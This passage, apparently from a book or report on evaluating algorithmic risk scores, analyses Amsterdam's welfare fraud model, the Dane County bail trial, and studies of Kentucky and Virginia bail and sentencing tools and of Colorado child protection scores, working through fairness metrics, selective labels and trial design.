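The analysts responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others when the model learns. The usual formula, set out in the course notes *Reweighting the Data*, gives each combination of group and outcome the weight

$$W = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{outcome})}{P(\text{group and outcome})}$$

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In a hypothetical set of 500 Western and 500 non-Western files, 200 of the Western and 300 of the non-Western ones are marked investigation-worthy. If nationality made no difference, each group would have 250. The 300 non-Western files therefore get a weight of 250 ÷ 300 = 0.83, and the 200 Western ones get 250 ÷ 200 = 1.25. For files marked sound, the weights are reversed,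 with 1.25 for non-Western and 0.83 for Western. Both groups then have the same share of investigation-worthy files in the weighted data, so the model gains less from using assets or addresses as a proxy for nationality. The analysts needed to know each person's nationality to calculate the weights, although the model never used it.

In Amsterdam the adjustment went in the same directions and removed most of the gap, leaving Western and non-Western applicants with almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

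Other gaps widened after reweighting. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that difference grew. The city had not checked for bias against parents. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew, and the rebuilt table helps to explain why. Suppose the model drops 80 of its weakest flags per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and half of those flags were wrong. The false positive share falls to the Dutch level of 13.7%, but only 30% of the remaining flags are wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants, so the gap in false discovery rates grows from 6 points to 9.

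Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equality between two large groups can hide unfairness within them. The model might treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Evaluators can only partly test for this, because each subdivision leaves fewer people to count.

### The live pilot

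The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023, though sources differ on the months. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, the Algorithm Register April to July, and Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, April to August. In the live pilot, the model screened every incoming application, and a flag could lead to a real investigation.

Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the reweighted model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city had built the model to reduce investigations, but they increased and were hardly more likely than before to find a problem.

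The account on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement may partly be about whether to count the share or the number of needless investigations. For example, if 55 of every 100 investigations used to be needless, and the model led to 130 investigations of which 65 were needless, the needless share would have fallen from 55% to 50%, but ten more people would have been investigated needlessly. The city's stated aim was fewer investigations, and by that standard the pilot failed. Lighthouse Reports' figures also come from the city's own data, though the match is imperfect, and officials who reran parts of their earlier analysis could not fully reproduce it.

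A more serious weakness is that nobody knows how caseworkers would have handled the same applications without the model. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model had fully replaced the manual process, so the city had nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center's article, however, describes a human reviewing each application at the same time. Both accounts could be true, since the procedure in the Algorithm Register suggests that employees looked at the applications after the model had sorted them. Because they already knew the model's answer, their reviews weren't an independent second opinion.

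Women and Dutch nationals were also the groups that caseworkers had wrongly singled out in the city's earlier check, and caseworkers might have done just as badly, or worse, in the summer of 2023. The pilot could therefore show that the model was biased, but not that it had made the service more biased.

The city could have kept a comparison group by randomly assigning applications to the model or to a caseworker. Alternatively, caseworkers could have judged every application without seeing the model's score, and investigators could have followed up every application flagged by either. Neither method would have found problems that both the model and the caseworkers missed.

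### Why the bias may have reversed

Chance is one candidate. The published accounts give the gap between women and men as a ratio, without the numbers behind it, so its precision depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half women and half men:

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | 2.2 points | −0.9 to 5.3 |
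| 20% | 24.4% | 4.4 points | 0.3 to 8.5 |

Chance could easily explain the gap in the first case, but barely in the second. Lighthouse Reports also examined eight demographic divisions. If there were no bias and the eight comparisons were independent, the probability that at least one would pass the usual test for significance would be about one in three (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34). The true figure is somewhat lower because the eight overlap, since three of them are age limits. Chance is a weaker explanation for the nationality gap, which Lighthouse Reports calls substantial.

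The threshold is another suspect. A score of 0.56 sounds like a 56% chance that an application deserves investigation, and among the training cases it may have meant that. But half of those cases deserved it. If only 7% of new applications do, and nothing else differs, the odds behind the score shrink accordingly:

$$\frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096$$

Odds of 0.096 to 1 are a probability of about 9%. The 7% is only a rough guide, because it is the proportion that caseworkers flagged, not the proportion that deserved to be flagged. Still, the calculation shows how a threshold that looks strict can let through many weak suspicions. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low.

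It treats the change in bias as a separate and harder puzzle, but a low threshold could have caused that too. Suppose that among 1,000 sound applications from each group, 40 non-Dutch and 20 Dutch ones score above 0.8, and another 90 non-Dutch and 150 Dutch ones score between 0.56 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 would wrongly flag 40 non-Dutch applicants and 20 Dutch ones, while a threshold of 0.56 would wrongly flag 130 non-Dutch applicants and 170 Dutch ones. Anything that raised scores between the shadow test and the pilot would have had a similar effect, even with the same threshold.

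Finally, the applicants may have changed. The pilot started more than a year after the last application in the shadow test. A model that flags 20% of sound applications from each group would have a false positive share of 10% for both groups if half of each group's applications were sound. If a year later 80% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications were sound, the shares would be 16% and 12%. By the city's chosen measure, the model would now be biased against Dutch applicants, even though it still flagged 20% of sound applications from each group.

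Without collecting new data, the city could have recalculated the gaps at several thresholds from the stored scores and investigation results, and compared the 2023 applicants with earlier ones using their files. It would have needed more applications to distinguish bias from chance.

### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he was ending the pilot. The council agreed the following April. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, has said the team could not "definitely" rule out discrimination and would have liked about 12 more months of testing. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot whose algorithm contained "enormous bias".

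According to Openresearch.amsterdam, he stopped because the project could not meet the condition of preventing unintended discrimination with certainty. No trial could meet that condition, because a sample can only show that a gap between groups is probably smaller than some amount. The city could have decided beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate. If about 10% of each group were wrongly flagged, measuring the gap to within 2 percentage points would take some 1,730 people per group, or 3,460 in total. Amsterdam received that many applications in roughly six to eleven months, depending on which dates for the pilot are right, so de Koning's 12 months would have been enough if the groups were of similar size. Testing whether the model's gap was larger than the caseworkers' with the same precision would have required a randomised trial of nearly 14,000 applications, which would have taken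 more than two years.

Some people see the outcome as a success for evaluation, because the city tried an idea cautiously, found that it did not work and dropped it before many people suffered. The city spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Australia's government, by contrast, ignored a worse result from its first internal test and carried on for five years. The comparison is fair for the decision to stop, but the evaluation was less successful as a measurement. The reweighted model did well in the shadow test, but that result did not hold up, and the reason could not be determined from the pilot.

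Others thought the city should never have run the experiment. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to it in March 2022. The council thought processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart told the city in November 2023 that the model carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that. He has also asked why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't claim them.

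Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) makes the broadest case against such systems. It argues that better data cannot remove the bias, because the data reflect an unequal society and officials' earlier choices about whom to suspect. It also objects to investigating people for resembling past offenders when nothing concrete in their own conduct suggests fraud. Amnesty's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders*, published in June 2026, calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration, including simple rule-based systems and those where a human makes the final decision.

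A better trial could test Amnesty's claim that these tools are consistently inaccurate. Amsterdam's pilot supports that claim only weakly, because a badly set threshold may have caused much of the inaccuracy. A trial could not resolve Amnesty's other objection, to judging people by their resemblance to others, which would apply even to a model with few errors. That objection also applies to caseworkers, who rely on resemblance when they send an application to investigators on a hunch, and whose bias the city had measured.

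Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the decision to stop it returned applicants to a process with biases of its own. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always said so. She and other advocates would rather the city had dealt with rising living costs and burdensome paperwork. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Bodaar said in spring 2025 that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. The Algorithm Register, last updated in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use.

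## Risk scores in American bail hearings

From 2017 to 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, included a risk score in randomly selected bail hearings, so researchers could compare decisions made with and without it. Amsterdam's pilot had no such comparison group, so it could not show whether caseworkers would have done better than the model. Kentucky and Virginia introduced scores without a trial, and economists later estimated the effects from natural experiments.

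A bail hearing sets the terms on which someone can leave jail to await trial. In Dane County, a court commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court, and cash bail, which is a deposit. The choice doesn't fully determine who goes free. Some people given cash bail pay it and leave, and some given signature bonds stay in jail because another authority, such as the immigration service, wants them.

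### The score and the trial

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system, not machine learning. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, created it in 2013 from more than 1.5 million past cases, according to The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017), an article in a Harvard Law School magazine. Staff can fill it in from court records without interviewing the defendant. It has nine inputs:

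- age at arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- charges already pending at the time of the offence
- earlier misdemeanour convictions
- earlier felony convictions
- earlier convictions for violence
- missed court dates in the past two years
- missed court dates before that
- any earlier sentence of incarceration

The assessment applies fixed weights to the answers to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. It does not use race or gender. Each county adds its own decision-making framework, a set of rules that converts the scores into a recommended type of bail and level of supervision. The commissioner may ignore the recommendation.

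The Access to Justice Lab, a research group at Harvard Law School, ran the trial after assuring judges that randomising would not infringe defendants' rights. A clerk gave each case the next number in sequence. If the number was even, staff printed the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them for the commissioner and both lawyers. If it was odd, the software blocked printing. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) write in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that this scheme was attractive because everyone in the courtroom could see the case number and notice a missing printout, and because nobody they spoke to could think of a way to manipulate the numbering.

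The commissioner always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record. The trial therefore compared the decisions the commissioner made with this information alone to those made with a risk score as well.

One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the vast majority of the cases. He told the researchers that he looked first at the score for the risk of missing court and paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too coarse. He also said that as he got to know the PSA, he became better at guessing what a withheld printout would have shown. If his guesses were good, the two groups received more similar treatment than the design intended, and the trial would underestimate the score's effect.

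Repeat arrests caused a related problem. The same person could have an even-numbered case in March and an odd-numbered one in June, when Hanson might remember the earlier printout. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, therefore analysed only each person's first hearing in the study, which left 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. This removes the effect of Hanson's memory of particular people, but not the effect of his growing knowledge of the formula. In another state, the Lab has since randomised by person, so that each defendant stays in one group.

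### Selective labels

A commissioner can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested for a new crime. A false positive is requiring cash bail from someone who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. Court records show the false negatives but not the false positives, which is known as the selective labels problem. Nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it.

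Dropping people with cash bail from the analysis can bias the results, because a skilled commissioner sets cash bail for the riskiest people, and those who remain are a safer group than defendants in general. Matching people with cash bail to similar people without it doesn't reliably correct this bias, because the commissioner may have acted on something said in the courtroom that was never entered in the database.

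### Measuring the change in false positives

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) showed that a randomised trial can measure how much a risk score changes the number of false positives, even though the number itself remains unknown.

In this example, each group has 1,000 cases, and "released" means given a signature bond. Without the score, the commissioner releases 700 people, and the police rearrest 175 of them. With the score, he releases 720, and the police rearrest 170. The unknown number of false positives without the score is *x*.

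| Per 1,000 cases | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and rearrested (false negatives) | 175 | 170 | −5 |
| Released and not rearrested (true negatives) | 525 | 550 | +25 |
| Needless cash bail (false positives) | *x* | *x* − 25 | −25 |
| Cash bail for someone who would have been rearrested (true positives) | 300 − *x* | 305 − *x* | +5 |

The third row follows from the second. Because chance formed the groups, both should contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Each of these people is either released, and so a true negative, or given cash bail, and so a false positive. If the score adds 25 true negatives, it must remove 25 false positives. Writing TN and FP for the shares of all cases in each category,

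$$FP_{\text{with}} - FP_{\text{without}} = TN_{\text{without}} - TN_{\text{with}} = 52.5\% - 55.0\% = -2.5 \text{ points}$$

False negatives fall by 0.5 points, and the misclassification rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong, falls by 3 points. But because *x* could be anything from 25 to 300, the commissioner's misclassification rate without the score could be anywhere from 20% to 47.5%, and the trial alone cannot narrow that range.

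Adding the two changes assumes that a needless demand for cash is as bad as a new arrest. An evaluator who disagrees can weight each false positive by *w* relative to a false negative, which makes the total change −0.5 − 2.5*w*. Both kinds of error fall here, so the score helps whatever the weight. If one rose and the other fell, whether the score helped would depend on *w*.

The method requires that the printout affect the defendant's behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues say that this condition fails if the judge tells the defendant about the recommendation and hearing it changes the defendant's behaviour. Greiner and colleagues observed that Hanson usually mentioned the printout when he announced his decision, and that staff often brought it up if he forgot. Hearing a risk score probably changes few people's behaviour.

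A bigger worry is that the analysis ignores supervision. The printout also recommended how closely to supervise people after release. Suppose the commissioner releases the same 700 people in both groups, but closer supervision in the printout group prevents five new arrests. False negatives fall by five and true negatives rise by five, so measured misclassification falls by one point even though the commissioner's choice of whom to release did not improve.

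### The score acting alone

Some officials would like to know whether the score could do better without the commissioner. The trial had no group in which the score decided, but staff calculated it for everyone, so researchers know what it would have recommended in each case. Suppose the two compare as follows among the 1,000 cases without a printout:

| | Score recommends release | Score recommends cash bail |
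|---|---|---|
| Commissioner releases | 500 | 200, of whom 70 are rearrested |
| Commissioner sets cash bail | 100, outcome unknown | 200 |

Where the score and the judge's decision match, their errors are the same. Following the score would have imposed cash bail on the 200 people in the top right cell, preventing 70 false negatives and adding 130 false positives. It would also have released the 100 people in the bottom left cell. Nobody knows how many of them would have been rearrested, but if the number is *k*, releasing them would have added *k* false negatives and removed 100 − *k* false positives.

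Since *k* can be anything from 0 to 100, the score makes between 40 fewer and 160 more errors than the commissioner, so total errors do not show which is better. But it makes between 30 and 130 more false positives, so it is harsher on harmless people whatever *k* is. Even when *k* = 0, the case most favourable to the score, it makes 70 fewer false negatives and 30 more false positives, so anyone who thinks a false positive is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false negative should prefer the commissioner.

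Randomisation can narrow the bounds. If the score would release 600 of every 1,000 people, and commissioners release 500 of those 600 without the printout but 530 with it, the number of missing outcomes per 1,000 falls from 100 to 70. Because randomisation makes the two groups alike, researchers can apply what they learn from one to the other.

### What the trial found

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the printout made the commissioner about 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation (95% confidence interval roughly 1.7 to 9.5). He still went against it in a substantial share of cases. When his decision differed from the recommendation, the recommendation was usually harsher.

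Accuracy did not improve significantly, either overall or for white, non-white, male or female defendants. The counts that Imai and colleagues published from an earlier version of the same data show how little moved:

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 | 202 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 | 503 |

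The method above gives a fall of 1.1 points in false negatives, 0.7 in false positives and 1.7 in misclassification. The 95% confidence interval for misclassification runs from a fall of 9.0 points to a rise of 5.5, which is consistent with either a useful gain or a real harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues nevertheless call their estimates relatively precise, and their adjustments for defendants' characteristics may have narrowed the interval a little. With 1,000 cases per group, even the 3-point gain in the invented example would be indistinguishable from zero. A trial would need about 10,000 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting that gain, which is more than Dane County could supply in several years.

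The findings on the score alone were clearer. Following it without a commissioner would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner imposed. For non-white defendants, the score's overall misclassification rate was also significantly higher than the commissioner's. The commissioner was the better choice for anyone who considers a false positive at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative, and the score was not clearly better at any relative weight between 0.01 and 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an open-weight language model that is now well behind the best ones, and its decisions were also harsher than the commissioner's.

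The researchers searched for cases in which a printout would help and found them only among defendants with high scores on both scales and a flag for violence. Restricting printouts to these cases would have lowered the misclassification rate by about one percentage point compared with using none.

These results come from one county and from interim data covering around 40% of the enrolled cases. Every decision is also judged by what would have happened after release, regardless of whether cash bail would have prevented it. If someone would be rearrested with or without cash bail, demanding it counts as a correct decision, even though it would not prevent the rearrest.

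The final results suggest that this last limit matters a great deal. In January 2024 the Lab published a summary of the whole trial, with two years of follow-up, by Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They estimated that the commissioner's bail decision would affect whether a defendant committed a new offence or missed court for only about 5% of defendants. If that is right, even a perfect score could have prevented little crime by guiding bail decisions.

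The effect on decisions was clearer in the full data. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, against 58% when he did not. More people got bail of $500 or less instead, which accounted for most of the difference. But 28% of defendants in the printout group and 27% in the other group committed a new crime before their case ended, a difference that chance could easily produce. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

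A second possible reason, according to Danser and colleagues, is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low ones. Selective labels weaken this evidence, because the commissioner may have kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, leaving a safer group to compare. *Public safety assessment* (DeMichele 2020) examined 164,597 cases in Kentucky and found that the PSA's accuracy was about what criminal justice researchers generally accept. That standard isn't very demanding, so a score can meet it and still add little to what an experienced commissioner already knows.

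The summary's conclusion that the PSA "caused no harms" is too strong. If the full trial enrolled about 4,700 cases, as the 40% figure implies, the 95% confidence interval for new crime runs from a decrease of about 1.5 percentage points to an increase of about 3.5. The summary's figures also point to a burden missing from its list of outcomes. For every 100 people who scored 5, about 13 more had to find cash for bail, and the researchers doubt that bail deterred anyone. Lower-risk people got easier terms, so the total burden may not have grown, but some of it shifted to people with higher scores.

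Hanson had believed the PSA improved his decisions. In December 2019 the researchers asked what he would say if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed hearings or time in jail, and he answered, "I'd be astonished." Although he had seen hundreds of cases with and without the PSA, his opinion was a poor guide to its effect.

From 3 January 2020 the county printed the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The study's interim report came seven months later and its final report four years later. By then the county had no group without the score in which to test improvements to it.

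### Natural experiments in other states

Most places that adopt a risk score never test it in a trial, so researchers have to rely on comparisons that government decisions happen to make possible. The simplest is between cases before and after the score was adopted. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the PSA in June 2014, and the research organisation MDRC studied more than 60,000 cases. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release* reports that the use of money bail fell and that neither missed hearings nor new crime increased.

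This result looks much better than Dane County's, but MDRC measured the combined effect of the PSA and related policy changes. The county it studied had also trained its judges, magistrates and court staff on when to release people. The training or the new policies might account for the entire effect. Arnold Ventures also paid for the PSA's development, so it has an interest in the favourable interpretation.

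A before-and-after study in Dane County would have had the same problem. Within about two years, the county cut the average wait for a hearing from over 65 hours to about 48, stopped drug-testing every released defendant, and began sending text-message reminders of court dates. Greiner and colleagues point out that these changes would make it hard to isolate the PSA's effect by comparing periods.

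Kentucky offers a better comparison. It has scored defendants since 1976, and from March 2011 its scale rated 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In June 2011 the state began recommending lenient bail, with no money up front, for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges already had the scores, so the reform gave them a recommendation but no new information about the defendant.

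Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), used this in a difference-in-differences analysis, the method section one illustrated with employment offices. The comparison group was high-risk defendants in the same courts, for whom the recommendation did not change. If the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose from 40% before the reform to 62% after it, while the share for high-risk defendants rose from 20% to 22%, the estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, 22 − 2 = 20 percentage points.

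The estimate is wrong if the reform also affected the high-risk group. A judge might read the lack of a lenient recommendation as a warning. If this lowered the high-risk rate from 20% to 15%, the estimate would be 22 + 5 = 27 points, and 5 of those points would come from harsher treatment of the high-risk group rather than leniency towards the other group.

Albright also used the cut-off between 13 and 14 points, above which defendants did not get the new recommendation. Because judges may already have treated defendants labelled "high risk" differently, Albright compared the gap at the cut-off after the reform with the gap before it, a design called differences-in-discontinuities. A plain regression discontinuity, like the one in the Wisconsin schools study, could not have separated the effect of the label from that of the recommendation. For example, if 35% of defendants with 13 points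 and 30% of those with 14 got lenient bail before the reform, and 50% and 30% did after it, the gap would have grown from 5 to 20 percentage points, so the recommendation would have added 15 percentage points. The March scale had been in use for only about three months before the reform, which limited the number of earlier cases available for comparison.

Albright found that lenient recommendations raised the use of lenient bail by 50%. Since judges had no new prediction to act on, the likely reason is that a lenient recommendation helps protect them from blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime is easier to blame if the official advice was to demand money.

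Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, concluded that reforms meant to keep low-risk people out of jail had little to no impact on incarceration in either state. Bail terms can change a lot while the jail population hardly changes, because a person who gets lenient bail instead of an affordable deposit would have gone home anyway. Stevenson's study of Kentucky, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that bail-setting changed a lot but releases rose only slightly, and that judges drifted back towards their old habits over the following years. A short evaluation that counted types of bail would have made the reform look successful.

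Virginia's tool was for sentencing, and it scored people convicted of low-level nonviolent offences. It was a weak predictor, because given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked the reoffender as riskier only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but found no solid evidence that reoffending fell.

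These studies cover whole states and many judges, and can follow a reform for years, but they depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check, such as assumptions about what would have happened to high-risk defendants in Kentucky without the reform. The Dane County trial needs fewer assumptions, but it tested one tool mostly on one commissioner. It is reassuring that studies with such different weaknesses all found that judges responded somewhat to the scores and that the outcomes the scores were supposed to improve changed little.

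### Simulated gains and judges' overrides

The potential gains are much larger in simulation. Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases and simulated letting it decide whom to jail. With the same number of people in jail, misconduct (chiefly missed court dates) would fall by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in misconduct.

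The researchers also had to deal with selective labels. New York assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers could therefore start with people whom lenient judges had released, use the model to select which of them to jail until the release rate matched a strict judge's, and compare misconduct among those still released with misconduct among the people the strict judge released. This method can show what happens when a model jails more people than a lenient judge does, but not what happens when it frees people whom every judge would jail.

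The simulation differs from the field studies in ways that all favour the model. It used a more flexible model than the PSA's nine-item points system. It compared jail with release, and someone in jail can't miss court. Dane County's commissioner instead chose between a promise to appear and a deposit, and many people paid the deposit and were released. Most importantly, the simulation assumed that judges always followed the model, so a government that leaves the decision to judges should expect a smaller benefit than the simulation estimates.

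Judges sometimes override a risk score to pursue aims that the score leaves out. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges in Virginia had always followed the tool, and found that the largest change would have been relatively more incarceration of defendants under 23. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. An evaluator who counts only reoffending would treat that leniency as an error. The same simulation suggested that racial disparities might have grown slightly.

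Other overrides are harder to defend. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. An audit of the algorithm would have missed this disparity because it arose when judges responded to the recommendations.

In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that the printout made the commissioner any better at picking which recommendations to reject. That finding doesn't show how good his overrides were without the printout. The chance assignment of judges is again useful for measuring the quality of overrides. Suppose a score recommends release for a large group of defendants. Some judges release nearly all of them, and the police rearrest 20%, which is a fair estimate of the rate for the whole group. A stricter judge who sees 1,000 such defendants overrides the score for 100 and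 releases 900. The full 1,000 should contain about 200 people who would be rearrested if released. If the police rearrest 153 of the 900, about 47 of the 100 detained people would have been rearrested, so the judge identified a higher-risk group that the score had missed. If the police rearrest 180 of the 900, the judge did no better than choosing the 100 at random.

Economists who applied this reasoning to bail judges in a large American city found that about 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant facts that it lacked. A court's average is therefore a poor guide to how any one judge performs. Dane County's results depend almost entirely on Hanson's decisions, and a weaker commissioner might have gained more from the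 printout. A score for child protection calls in Colorado, for example, did help the staff who received it.

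## Risk scores for child protection calls in Colorado and Pennsylvania

Between November 2020 and March 2022, a large Colorado county showed its child protection workers a risk score for a random selection of reported families and withheld it for the rest. The trial found signs of a benefit, unlike the bail trial in Dane County, which found no clear effect on outcomes. Children in families whose scores were shown had fewer hospital visits of the kinds that often accompany maltreatment. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a similar score in 2016 without a trial, so researchers there have had to compare the years before and after.

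### The decision and the score

American child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year from people who suspect child abuse or neglect. Staff often have only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. A missed case can leave a child in danger, and a needless investigation can be intrusive and traumatic. In the Colorado county, teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning, read out the new reports, look up each family's history and talk until they agree. They investigate about 30% of reports. Some of the other families are offered help, but many never learn that anyone reported them.

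The score runs from 1 to 20 and ranks children by the chance that the authorities will place them in foster care within two years. That chance is under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for 15 and 48% for 20 (Grimon and Mills, *Better Together?*, 2026). The model is a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting yes-or-no events, fitted to about 500,000 past records. It relies mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and leaves out race, ethnicity and disability. It also does not use the new allegation, which only the team knows about. Given one child whom the authorities later removed and one whom they did not, the model ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time.

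The designers chose to predict removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records, but it is an imperfect measure of maltreatment. Caseworkers and judges decide on removals, so the model's scores reflect their habits as well as the facts. The training data omit children whose abuse nobody reports and count a child removed by an overcautious court as a high-risk case.

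Allegheny's tool predicts the same event. The county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) describes the score as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead calls it the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which is more than the model was built to predict.

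### Randomising households

The trial covered 4,681 children. Software assigned each household to have its score available or not when the household first came up, and that assignment held for any later reports. Teams did not have to look at the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the discussions when it was available. Grimon and Mills compared the groups by intention to treat, so the results include families whose score was available but not consulted.

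Keeping each child in the same group matters because the average child in the trial had 2.2 reports during it. In another agency, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022) ran a trial of a similar tool that randomised by team and day, so a family reported again could be assigned to a different group. If a child's first report falls in the group without scores and three more follow, each with a 50% chance of being scored, the chance that a team sees a score for at least one of those three is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. The child's later injuries then depend partly on decisions that workers made with the score, which contaminates the comparison group. Comparing children by their first assignment would measure little more than the effect of one extra discussion with a score.

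According to Grimon and Mills, the Fitzpatrick trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. But the re-randomisation and disruption from COVID-19 left it with little chance of detecting a real effect on later outcomes for children.

Randomising households also keeps siblings together, since one investigation covers every child in the home. Families split up and recombine, so the Colorado researchers tied each assignment to the mother. The software overwrote some assignments in the first months, and the researchers dropped 238 children whose original group they could not establish. A correction in March 2021 caused another error for children with no mother on record. The software assigned their siblings separately and put the whole family in the score group if any one of them was assigned to it, so three siblings had a one-in-eight chance of being in the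 comparison group instead of one in two. The analysis adjusts for the number of siblings in these families. Another 80 children moved from the comparison group to the score group during the trial.

The same workers handled both groups, so they could have applied what they learned from the scores to the comparison group, as the Dane County commissioner may have done. There is no sign of this in the estimated benefit, which was about as large for children who entered in the third quarter of the trial as for those who entered in the first, but these estimates are imprecise.

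### Fewer injuries, with wide margins

An agency's own records are a poor guide to whether children are safer, because a score can change how many families the agency investigates or separates without preventing any injuries. Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records, which the model's developers did not have. They started counting 30 days after the first report, since an investigation can itself send a child to a doctor.

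They had registered six hospital measures before the analysis. They chose the last two measures in this table later:

| Measure | Without the score | Change with the score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions per 100 | 54.3 | −6.9 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Substance-related visits per 100 | 7.9 | −3.4 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Avoidable emergency visits per 100 | 13.7 | −1.6 (−12%) | 0.335 |
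| Visits for assault or self-harm per 100 | 1.5 | −0.5 (−34%) | 0.142 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per 100 | 1.2 | −0.2 (−16%) | 0.585 |
| Combined harm index (added later) | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index (added later) | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. None of the six registered measures has a *p*-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. For injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. All six measures moved towards less harm, but they overlap because one hospital visit can count towards several of them.

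The researchers built the harm index by putting the six measures on a common scale and averaging them with equal weights. The confidence interval for the change in the index runs from −0.099 to −0.001, so it only just excludes zero. A fall of 0.05 is about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. Because the plan did not say how to combine the measures, Grimon and Mills tried four other ways, which gave *p*-values from 0.045 to 0.10. The score probably prevented some harm, but the evidence is far short of the *p* < 0.005 standard that some methodologists want for a new causal claim. The agency could not have detected a benefit from its own records, because repeat reports fell by only about 5%, which chance could easily explain, and the trial was too small to estimate the effect on removals with much precision.

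The overall investigation rate did not change. One regression estimated a difference of 0.1 percentage points, plus or minus about 4. But the rate appears to have changed for Black children with below-median scores. Workers without the score investigated these children about 43 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children, according to the regression table (the main text gives 60). Among workers with the score, the gap nearly disappeared.

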